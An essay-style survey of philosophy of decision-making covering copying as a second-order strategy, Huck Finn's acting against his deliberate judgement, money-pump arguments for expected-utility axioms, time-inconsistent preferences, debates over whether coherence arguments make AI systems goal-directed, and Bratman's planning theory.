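In the paper's simple example of copying, Fred decides to drink whatever the host is drinking at dinner parties. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list this with rules, presumptions and routines, but it fits that group imperfectly. Fred's policy needs little thought beforehand, and it doesn't specify what he will drink, which might be wine at one house and water at the next.

The policy resembles delegation in that someone else's choice determines Fred's. But a delegate takes on work for another person, whereas the host would have chosen a drink anyway. The woman in the village likewise adds nothing to her neighbours' work when she plants beans in the same week as they do. Copying therefore usually takes little effort, both before and at the moment of decision, and it avoids the unfairness of burdening a delegate.

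Copying also gives her less control than delegation would. She could ask a delegate to take into account that her field is wetter than most, but her neighbours choose for their own fields, and some of them may be copying too. She can still choose whom to copy and when to stop, but those choices take effort.

A farmer can adopt "copy the neighbours" as a rule or as a presumption. If she follows it as a rule, she plants when they do even if she learns that they have misread the calendar. If she treats it as a presumption, she still plants without checking their reasons, but she stops copying them if she finds out about the mistake. The presumption saves her nearly as much thought, and her copying still depends on her goal, since she would give it up if it plainly defeated that goal.

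Whether copying is worthwhile depends partly on how many decisions she expects. As a rough generalisation, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that rational people try to minimise the sum of the costs of deciding and the costs of error. For *n* similar decisions, we can write the total as

T = B + n(m + e),

where B is the cost of thinking beforehand, m is the cost of thinking at each decision, and e is the average cost of mistakes per decision. Suppose she measures all three in hours. If she decides each case for herself, she spends nothing beforehand, three hours on each decision and an average of one hour putting right her mistakes, so T = 4n. If she copies, she first spends ten hours finding out which neighbours do well. Each decision then takes a quarter of an hour, but mistakes cost her two hours, because what suits them doesn't always suit her. Now T = 10 + 2.25n.

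For five decisions, thinking for herself takes slightly less time than copying, at 20 hours against 21.25. From six decisions onwards copying is faster, and for forty it takes 100 hours instead of 160, even though her mistakes lose her twice as much time. Real decisions are harder to compare because they also involve anxiety, boredom, regret and guilt. The calculation also leaves out some people's wish to escape responsibility, even for a decision they would have made correctly.

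The same reasoning applies to choosing a strategy. If people carefully compared all the strategies every time, they would take on the burdens they hoped to avoid. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that institutions sometimes choose a strategy deliberately, but that individuals often make a rapid assessment instead. They think it is often fortunate that people do not generally make these choices self-consciously, though they would like societies to make theirs more explicit. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023), a later version of the article that opens his book *Decisions about Decisions*, keeps the same definition and strategies. On this account, a person can have a sensible second-order strategy without much deliberation, so the strategy alone does not show that she is a deliberate agent.

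### Huckleberry Finn

Some philosophers claim more broadly that people can act for good reasons without deliberating, and even against their own deliberate judgement. Nomy Arpaly's best-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from a slaveholding town, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck means to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

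On Arpaly's reading, Huck acts for a good reason, not merely out of weakness. During their time together he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to protect Jim, although he has no principle that would let him recognise it as a good reason. Someone who told the same lie only because he had lost his nerve in front of the armed men would deserve less credit.

When Huck deliberates, he is also copying his neighbours' morality. He takes from them the principle that a slave is property and never questions it. He departs from their morality only when he does not act on his own conclusion. After the men have gone, he makes a second-order decision of his own, to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

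A more general argument starts from the fact that deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. A gardener comparing seed catalogues may stop because supper is ready. If she could act for a reason only after deliberating, she would first have to deliberate about whether to stop, and before that about whether to deliberate about stopping. People must therefore respond to some reasons without deliberating, and ordinary deliberation depends on these responses. McAninch (2015) cites Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, and Peter Railton, as raising a regress of this kind against the *guidance condition*, which requires an agent to reflectively recognise a reason in order to act for it. Korsgaard accepts this condition. Its supporters want to ensure that the agent takes an active part in what she does, since otherwise we could not properly hold her answerable for it.

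The regress defeats the view that every action for a reason needs earlier deliberation. A defender of the guidance condition could require only that the agent would endorse her reason if she reflected. Huck is a problem for that version too, because he did reflect and reached the wrong conclusion. Frankfurt doesn't need to weaken his view in this way, because he says that a person's will can match her higher-order volitions in a "thoughtless and spontaneous" way, as when someone who wants to be kind is naturally moved by kindness. He allows people to form those volitions in any way, even capriciously, but he does require that they have them. Huck wants to be moved by what he takes to be his duty.

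Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, considers a related separation between the ability to deliberate and act on the result and the ability to recognise reasons as reasons. Many theorists connect the two. If someone can have the first ability without the second, the copier might work out from her neighbours' behaviour when to plant, and plant then, without thinking of their example as a justification.

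Huck's case shows that a person can act well without deliberate agency, and that more deliberation can make her act worse when she starts from bad principles. But it gives no general reason to trust feeling over judgement, since another boy from the same town might have decided on principle to protect Jim and then betrayed him out of prejudice. A defender of deliberation can also say that Huck needed to deliberate better, because deliberate agency would include questioning what his town had taught him about property.

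### What rebuilding can cost

Questioning one's principles also has practical risks. Raemon concedes that rebuilding one's way of deciding can set a person back at first, and says he has seen some people hurt themselves in the attempt. He thinks it takes social resilience, openness to new experience and something like stability or common sense, which not everyone has. He accepts the early losses in return for policies that a person can know have good results.

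A commenter, Matt Goldenberg, was not persuaded that the conflict is only temporary. Raemon had said that small improvements in self-understanding, coherence and dealing with other agents generally improve a person's life. Goldenberg replied that he often had to move away from such improvements to make his life better, because "sometimes efficient native code is in direct opposition to naive rationality". He uses native code, which is software that runs directly on a computer's processor, as a metaphor for what the brain does easily. For example, an experienced gardener may judge when to plant by the feel of the soil, and she might become slower and less accurate if she had to score each plot on a list of criteria first.

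Neither Raemon nor Goldenberg offers evidence beyond personal experience. Goldenberg's objection may be narrower than it sounds, because he specifies "naive" rationality. A less naive reasoner could notice that the gardener's touch works better than the list and decide not to interfere with it, which would be a reflective policy of not reflecting in certain cases. Raemon thinks some extra coherence can save people wasted effort even if agency doesn't follow a simple mathematical theory.

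They would still need to know which habits to leave alone. In another exchange under the essay, the commenter TurnTrout argued that following one's gut is rational if it is a good idea in expectation, given what one knows. Raemon answered that this is hard to know without either a lot of experience or a clear theory. The same difficulty applies to relying on other people's habits. A villager who has watched her neighbours' harvests for ten years has some relevant experience, while one who arrived last month has very little.

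## Coherent preferences at a time and over time

A person can carefully choose her goals and how she makes decisions and still have conflicting preferences. Decision theorists have exact conditions that preferences must meet to avoid conflict at a single time, but they disagree about whether everyone ought to meet them. These conditions do not cover preferences that change over time, as when someone wants one thing on Monday and another on Friday.

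### Four conditions and a theorem

The conditions apply to preferences among lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Planting beans when the harvest is uncertain is a lottery, and so is an outcome that is certain. X ≿ Y means that someone likes X at least as much as Y. She strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold, she is indifferent, written X ∼ Y.

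- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then she also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of the two.

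According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, someone's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all X and Y,

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where o runs over the outcomes and p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. Anyone who meets the conditions therefore chooses as though she were comparing expected utilities. The theorem puts no limit on what she may want. The numbers have no independent meaning either, since doubling them all or adding a million to each leaves every preference as it was.

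Many people break independence in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised. It has four lotteries:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 and L2 have the same last column, and so do L3 and L4. In the other two columns, L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4. Under independence, the shared column should make no difference, so anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4. But many people choose L1, which guarantees $1M, over L2, and L4 over L3. No utility function fits both choices, because preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11 u($1M) to be greater than 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring L4 to L3 requires it to be smaller.

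### A money pump with prices

The usual argument against violating these conditions is that doing so can cost a person money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells what he takes to be the first example, from 1955. A university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). She could also be an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She chooses by rank unless the salaries are far apart, in which case she chooses by salary. So she prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. The dean knows this and charges $20 for each change of contract.

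| Exchange | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She made each exchange because the new contract was worth over $20 more to her than the old one. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same exchanges again.

### Foresight, and a pump that survives it

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could have thwarted it. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson supposes that the candidate knows every offer in advance. To keep the sums simple, we can assume that the first two exchanges are free and the third costs $20, with A⁻ standing for contract A less $20.

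She can use backward induction, reasoning from the last offer to the first. At the third offer she would pay, because she prefers A⁻ to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, while refusing it would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer then means ending up with C, which she prefers to A. She makes that one free exchange and stops, without paying the dean anything.

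The answer to this escape is to ask for the money first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, use a series of this kind, which Gustafsson later calls the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate holds A throughout, and the dean makes up to three offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will leave her alone.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B, and the dean will leave her alone.
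3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C or keep A.

At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so she takes A⁻ and pays the $20. She knows when she pays that she could keep A for free by refusing all three offers.

An earlier money pump by Rabinowicz also worked against people with foresight. It repeated offers that the person had refused, and it assumed that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. The upfront version does not need that assumption. She reasons by backward induction and pays at once, which ends the series, so the argument assumes only that she is rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

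### The premises

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences has six premises, which in plainer words are:

1. If someone prefers X to Y, there is some price, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to have X instead of Y.
2. She uses backward induction, at least at offers that she can reach without an irrational choice.
3. What it is rational to choose at an offer depends only on what she can still get from there.
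4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
5. If a set of preferences forces someone to be irrational in some possible situation, that set is irrational in every situation.
6. The series of offers is possible.

The fifth premise separates this argument from practical advice. Gustafsson holds that being rational can't depend on the luck of never being tested. He does not claim that people with cyclic preferences are likely to meet such a dean, or that their preferences are bad for them. Raemon recommended coherence for its benefits, and someone who wants those benefits would also have to know how often her own cyclic preferences leave her worse off.

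The candidate might also object that A⁻ misdescribes what she gets at the first offer. She would be getting "contract A, having paid for what I could have kept", and she might like that less than B. Gustafsson replies that if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices could count as irrational. In his view, two outcomes differ only if a rational person could care about the difference, and a rational person would not care about being money-pumped for its own sake. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a claim about what people may care about, as well as on the structure of their preferences.

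### From cycles to transitivity and independence

Someone's preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. She might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between C and A. Gustafsson turns this pattern into a cycle by introducing A⁻, which is A minus a small sum of money. Since she is indifferent between C and A, she should prefer C to A⁻. If the sum is small enough, she still prefers A⁻ to B. Her preferences then form the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, which the dean can exploit.

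The tipping step is itself a small piece of transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges, so he offers another route. Take three gambles on an event with three possible results:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

Whatever the result, she likes what G1 gives at least as much as what G2 gives, and for two of the three results she likes it more, so she should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, which again forms a cycle. Both arguments assume that her preferences are complete, because otherwise she might be unable to compare C with A.

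The argument for independence is similar. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble that yields B or else C to one that yields A or else C with the same probabilities. She holds the gamble on B. An exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If she refuses and the gamble yields B, he will offer to exchange B for A, and she knows she will accept. Refusing therefore leaves her with the gamble on A, which she likes less, so she pays to keep the gamble she already had. For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who would not risk even the smallest chance of sudden death for a second candy bar violates continuity, and few would think her foolish.

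### When preferences change with time

In all these arguments, the person's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising them. A person's preferences may be coherent every day and still change from one day to the next.

One common formula for the present value of a delayed reward is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is now the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply delay reduces its value. Let k be 1 per day, and let the choice be between 6 units on day 10 and 10 units on day 11.

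| Judged on | 6 units on day 10 | 10 units on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10 units |
| Day 9 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 10 units |
| Day 10 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/2 = 5.00 | 6 units |

The preference reverses halfway between day 9 and day 10, although neither reward has changed and she has learned nothing new. On any single day, the formula still gives each reward one number, so her preferences that day are complete and transitive.

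Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. If each day of delay multiplied a reward's value by the same factor d, the later reward would always be worth 10d/6 times as much as the earlier one. On every day up to day 10, someone with d = 0.9 would prefer the later reward, and someone with d = 0.5 would prefer the earlier one. The formula with k reverses the preference because an extra day reduces a reward's value by a much larger proportion when there is no delay than when the delay is already ten days.

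### Three ways to deal with a later self

Suppose she now has a claim to the 6 units. On day 0 she can pay 0.1 to exchange it for the claim to the 10 units, and on day 10 she can pay 0.5 to change back. The outcome depends on how she takes her later choices into account.

A *myopic* chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she will make. On day 0 the exchange is worth 0.83 − 0.1 = 0.73 to her, against 0.55 for keeping what she has, so she accepts. On day 10 she can have 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 at once or a reward worth 5, so she changes back. She ends up with the reward she started with and has lost 0.6. Gustafsson distinguishes the myopic chooser from a *naive* one, who picks the best plan without asking whether she will keep to it. Here a naive chooser would plan to wait for the 10 units but would still lose 0.6, so planning alone does not prevent the loss.

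A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. The economists Robert Strotz, in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond, in the 1970s, developed this approach. The sophisticated chooser sees that she would later undo the exchange, so from day 0 making it is worth 5.5/11 − 0.1 = 0.40. Doing nothing is worth 0.55, so she does nothing. If she could make the exchange irrevocable for another 0.1, it would be worth 0.83 − 0.2 = 0.63, and she would do so. Odysseus took a similar precaution when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

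A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and then acts on it, even when she would have chosen otherwise without the plan. She makes the exchange on day 0, refuses to change back on day 10, and waits. The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice.

| Chooser | Receives | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 6 units on day 10 | 0.6 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind herself | 6 units on day 10 | 0 |
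| Sophisticated, able to bind herself | 10 units on day 11 | 0.2 |
| Resolute | 10 units on day 11 | 0.1 |

The resolute chooser does best as judged from day 0, but on day 10 she turns down an option worth 5.5 to her for one worth 5. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if her preference already takes account of everything she cares about. He looks for a better description of what resolute people do and finds none that helps them against money pumps. If making the plan changed her preferences, she escaped by giving up the preferences that caused the problem, which concedes the argument. If the plan removed her ability to deviate, binding herself was a further option, as it was for Odysseus, and may have drawbacks. She may also care about keeping to a plan because it is hers, but Gustafsson denies that having decided to do something is a reason to do it.

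In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. But he argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole series of actions.

These objections are stronger against someone who uses resoluteness to protect cyclic preferences than against someone whose preference has reversed. In the discounting case, for nine and a half days she wanted to wait, and by the end of the tenth she may wish she had waited. The formula gives no reason to let her preference on day 10 overrule the others, except that she has it when she acts. The theory of plans and intentions addresses whether a past decision can be a reason in its own right.

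The sophisticated chooser and the myopic chooser change their minds on the same day, but the sophisticated chooser foresees the change, which gives her a weak kind of stability that the myopic chooser lacks.

### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which a man's preferences stay fixed, but a long series of choices leaves him worse off than when he started. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, and he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems to bring him money and no extra pain. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

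No single step looks like a mistake, but the whole series is plainly a disaster for the man. His preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Gustafsson dismisses the case in a footnote because the argument against cycles shows that such preferences are irrational. That may be right, but the argument doesn't settle which of his 1,001 preferences the man should give up.

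Gustafsson points out that someone may be unable to taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, and yet taste the difference between one and three. She can then tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. In the same way, two neighbouring settings may feel alike while only the higher one feels worse than 0. The man would then have some reason to think that moving from the lower setting to the higher makes him worse off, even though he feels no difference between them.

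Relying on foresight alone leads him to odd choices. Suppose that a rise of fewer than ten settings is always worth the money to him and that a rise of ten or more never is. From 991 upwards he would go on to 1,000. At 990, going on would mean a rise of ten, so he would stop. By the same reasoning he would stop at 980 and at every lower multiple of ten, including 0. If he is sophisticated, he therefore never starts, although he would prefer setting 9 and $90,000 to setting 0 and no money. If the dial ran to 1,005, he would stop at 5. Where he stops therefore depends on whether the dial ends at 1,000 or 1,005, even though he would never choose a setting anywhere near that high.

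A resolute man could plan to stop at 9 and do so, even though he would then prefer to take one more step. Quinn thought the self-torturer should settle on a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

### What does avoiding losses prove?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses losses like these to argue for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His central idea is the *dominated strategy*, one that does strictly worse than some other available strategy. In his example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3. No single exchange rate between the fruits fits all her trades, and Yudkowsky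 argues that whenever there is no such rate, the trader could have ended up with more.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who only wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. An administrator who never wastes money in this way acts as though he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name it. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to uncertain outcomes and argues that people who avoid dominated strategies must act as if they multiplied utilities by probabilities. He also suggests that a powerful AI system that never visibly defeats its own purposes will look coherent to us, which is why the argument has mattered to people who worry about what such systems might pursue.

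The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can infer almost nothing about behaviour from coherence alone. Ronny Fernandez sets out the objection in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. All behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. For example, a machine that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of the utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history.

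In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then to come home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she cared about the trip and not only about where she ended up.

Alice could give the same excuse if she enjoyed trading. Her loss counts as a loss only because Yudkowsky assumes that she wants fruit and doesn't care how she gets it. He acknowledges needing some such assumption. His argument works well for people whose wants we already know, but it can't show from the outside that something has wants. Gustafsson faced the same problem when he had to restrict which outcomes a person may treat as different, and the maximum-entropy measure of goal-directedness has it too.

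Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also grants the logical point but still holds that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits that pressure to creatures whose choices can thwart their preferences. This includes Alice if she wants the fruit to eat. Once she notices the missing apples, she has a reason to settle on a trading rate, and her trades will then more reliably get her the fruit she wants. The twitching machine has no such loss to notice, so it has no reason to change. The pressure can therefore make an agent that already has goals pursue them more consistently, but this doesn't show that every capable system will come to have goals.

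### Preferences with gaps

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), attacks an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems to show that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley finds that none of the usual candidates states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments connect conditions such as these with losses, but they aren't theorems, because they need premises that one can reject.

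Thornley rejects a premise in the argument for completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. She can avoid losing money because of this gap by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Without this policy, she might trade the egg for the album and then trade back, ending up with the egg and a dollar less than she started with. Thornley argues that the policy protects her against every money pump for completeness. It also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows the offers in advance and uses backward induction.

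Gustafsson has a pump designed to force the loss. The owner of the egg gets up to four offers:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the matter.
2. She can pay $2 to keep the egg and end the matter.
3. She can exchange the egg for the album and end the matter.
4. She can keep the egg or exchange it for the album less $1.

At the last offer she might take either option, so she should take the album at the third offer to avoid the risk of ending up with the album less $1. At the second offer, she might then either pay $2 or continue to the third offer and take the album. If she refuses the first offer, she therefore risks paying $2 and cannot get anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she pays the dollar.

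Thornley's policy blocks this reasoning. After refusing to pay $1, she would never pay $2, and after refusing the album, she would never take the album less $1. If she refuses the first offer, she can end up with only the egg or the album at full value, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson had already considered policies of this kind and denies that rationality requires them. By the fourth offer, the album at full value is no longer available, and he sees nothing irrational in taking the album less $1 when she doesn't prefer the egg to it. Even if he is right, this doesn't refute Thornley, who wants to know what capable agents will do. Such an agent could adopt the policy because it takes little effort and prevents losses, even if dropping it wouldn't be irrational. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that the gaps in people's incomplete preferences are enough to make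 them vulnerable to money pumps. These people could still follow a policy that keeps them from making the trades. A further difficulty comes from Doody's main argument that, on any plausible theory for such people, they will also violate transitivity if they accept that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another.

If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, full independence and continuity are undermined too, because they all assume completeness. His arguments against cyclic preferences, and against preferring A to B but a chance of B to the same chance of A, don't assume it. A person can therefore have good reason to get rid of her cycles without having good reason to rank everything she might be offered. A villager who can't rank two kinds of seed may let her neighbours' choice settle the matter, and she will lose nothing by leaving them unranked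 as long as she remembers what she has already turned down.

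## Keeping to plans and past decisions

A villager who can't rank two kinds of seed still has to plant one. Once she has chosen, she has to order the seed, clear a bed and keep that bed free. These steps depend on her intentions as well as her preferences, and intentions have to fit together in ways that wishes do not. The philosopher Michael Bratman points out that people often have ends they know they cannot achieve together. Someone may want both a large garden and a flat in the middle of town, but she can't sensibly plan to have both.

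### Three norms and a house move

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) names three norms for plans: consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. Suppose a woman decides in March to move to a house near her sister's on 14 June. Her plan is still partial, since she has settled the house and the date but not how to move her furniture. But it already affects her thinking, because she now has to find a way to move the furniture, and she turns down weekend work on 14 June without weighing it up.

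*Plan consistency* requires that she could carry out all her plans together, given what she believes about the world. If she has also promised to be at a wedding abroad on 14 June, she has to change one of the two plans. *Means-end coherence* requires her to settle on the means her plan needs, in time to use them. If she believes that she needs a van to move and must book it by the end of May, by then she has to book it or give up the move. *Stability* requires her to keep the plan unless she has a special reason to reconsider it, such as a surveyor's report of damp. Consistency and means-end coherence apply to plans held at one time, so they belong to coherence in the strict sense.

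Means-end coherence is rarely as strict as the van example suggests. In his review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram observes that an end seldom has only one means. The woman might borrow a trailer or sell the furniture, so she can reject any one means without giving up the move.

Some philosophers think these norms are really norms for belief. On their view, someone who intends to move on 14 June believes that she will. If she also believes that moving requires a van and that she won't get one, her beliefs contradict each other, and that contradiction is her only mistake. Bratman replies that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. The woman might wrongly think she has decided to book a van. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but her plan would still lack a step she knows it needs.

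### Two reasons to keep to a plan

Bratman first defended planning as a help to limited minds. People can't constantly reconsider everything. A woman who chose a house in March can ignore houses that come on the market in April.

He later decided this defence was incomplete, because it supports a general habit of keeping to plans but not keeping to a plan in every case. Critics of rule-utilitarianism raised the same problem about lying. A policy of never lying may have the best results overall, but that does not explain why someone should tell the truth when she knows a lie would do more good. The woman may have a free evening in April and good reason to think another look at the market would improve her choice. Millgram says she seems to be a "plan-worshipper" if she refuses to look.

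Bratman therefore adds that the norms correspond to conditions a person must meet to govern herself. A person governs herself at a given time when her own standpoint guides what she does. For a planning agent, this standpoint includes her plans and her general policies about what matters, and it has to be coherent enough to settle where she stands. If the woman intends both to move house on 14 June and to spend that day abroad, she has no settled position on where she will be, and so nothing that could guide her.

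In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) uses the case of Ulysses at the mast to explain why governing oneself over time requires more than carrying out a plan. Ulysses's plan succeeds only because the ropes stop him from acting on his own standpoint while the Sirens sing. Bratman calls this self-management over time. For self-governance over time, Ulysses would also have to govern himself at each relevant moment.

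A person could do that and still fail to govern himself over time. Bratman takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man in wartime France must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't compare the two values on a common scale. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, although he has learned nothing new. Each decision reflects something he values, and if his preferences contain a gap of the kind Thornley defends, they don't forbid the switch. But Bratman calls this "shuffling" and thinks it reduces the young man's self-governance over time, because his later decision doesn't carry forward the earlier one.

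Not every change of plan has this effect. A law student might switch from criminal law to tort law and keep her larger plan of getting the degree. If she has learned something that gives her a conclusive reason to switch, sticking to criminal law would be mere stubbornness.

Bratman explains why the connections between earlier and later plans matter by comparing them with the connections between people who act together. When two people carry a piano upstairs, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to what the other does. The woman who is moving house relates to her earlier and later selves in a similar way. In March she expects to move through the intention she will still have in June, and in June she fills in the details to fit what she has already arranged. The comparison is only partial, because what she does in June can't influence what she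 did in March. Bratman finds a closer parallel in a cathedral built over several generations, since the later builders can respond to the earlier ones but not the reverse.

He does not think that the earlier self makes a bargain with the later one, as McClennen, the defender of resolute choice, suggests. A person's March self will not be there in June to respond if her June self breaks the agreement.

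Temptation is a harder case for Bratman's account. Someone decides in the morning to drink only one glass at a party, knowing that by evening she will think it better to drink more and that she would later regret doing so. At the party, she must either act against her current judgement or break with her earlier plan. Bratman answers that she may also care about governing herself over time for its own sake. This concern is part of her standpoint at the party, and it may be strong enough to make her judge that one glass is better. He accepts that other concerns will sometimes outweigh it.

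Millgram doubts that most people care so much about governing themselves. Many take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims, rearrange their plans by telephone from one minute to the next, or long for an uncontrollable passion to sweep them away. He also thinks that a battalion commander who carries out other people's orders needs coherent plans as much as someone who runs her own life, and that incoherent planning should be irrational for the same reason in both cases. This is a strong objection, and it also applies to people who copy others. A villager who plants when her neighbours do lets them set the date, but she still needs to have seed ready by then.

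### Why yesterday's decision should bind today

Following even the simplest plan raises a philosophical puzzle. Nefsky and Tenenbaum's *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy* gives the example of someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito at a particular restaurant, and walks there at noon. If she simply carries out the decision, her earlier self seems to be in charge of her. If she decides again at noon, deciding at breakfast was pointless. The problem of diachronic autonomy, or autonomy over time, is to explain how a decision can settle what she does later without taking away her control.

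David Velleman answers that a decision must give the later self a new reason to act on it. Sarah Paul suggests what such a reason might be. If a person drops even a trivial decision, she gets evidence that her decisions do not determine what she does, and this makes it harder for her to rely on them when she needs to, for example when resisting temptation. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that the person at Taco Hut would then be eating the burrito partly to protect her ability to make decisions, although she had chosen it because it would be delicious. They also point out that giving someone a new reason can be a form of coercion, as when a robber gives his victim a reason to hand over a wallet.

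Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, tries to avoid adding anything to the case for the action itself. He thinks people divide the work of deliberation between different times, so that the later self can treat the earlier one as an expert who has already done it. The decision gives her what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account. She acts as she decided to, without weighing the options again. On Ferrero's account, she is entitled to do this if four conditions hold:

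- When she made the decision, she was not irrational or weak-willed in a way that disqualifies it.
- Her conditions for deliberating were good enough then and have not improved since.
- She decided from the same practical standpoint, meaning the basic concerns and values, that she has now.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated now in conditions as good as the earlier ones, and without any present irrationality.

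Suppose the woman spent three weekends in March comparing two houses. In early June, tired and surrounded by boxes, she starts to wonder about the one she didn't choose. If she compared them again in this state, she might well choose differently. Ferrero's fourth condition therefore concerns what she would decide if she were as rested and well informed as she was in March. She can be more confident that her past self shared her values than that a neighbour shares them.

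The exclusionary reason is defeasible. She can set it aside if she has grounds to doubt the decision itself, for example if she finds that she misread the price in March, and Ferrero expects her to watch for obvious signs of such grounds. But she can't outweigh it, as she could an ordinary reason, by remembering that the other house has a bigger kitchen, because she has agreed not to weigh the kitchen again. If someone properly challenges her, she should also be able to defend the decision on its merits or show why she is entitled to rely on it, not just say that she decided in March. If she accepted all her past decisions uncritically, she would hand control of her conduct to her past self.

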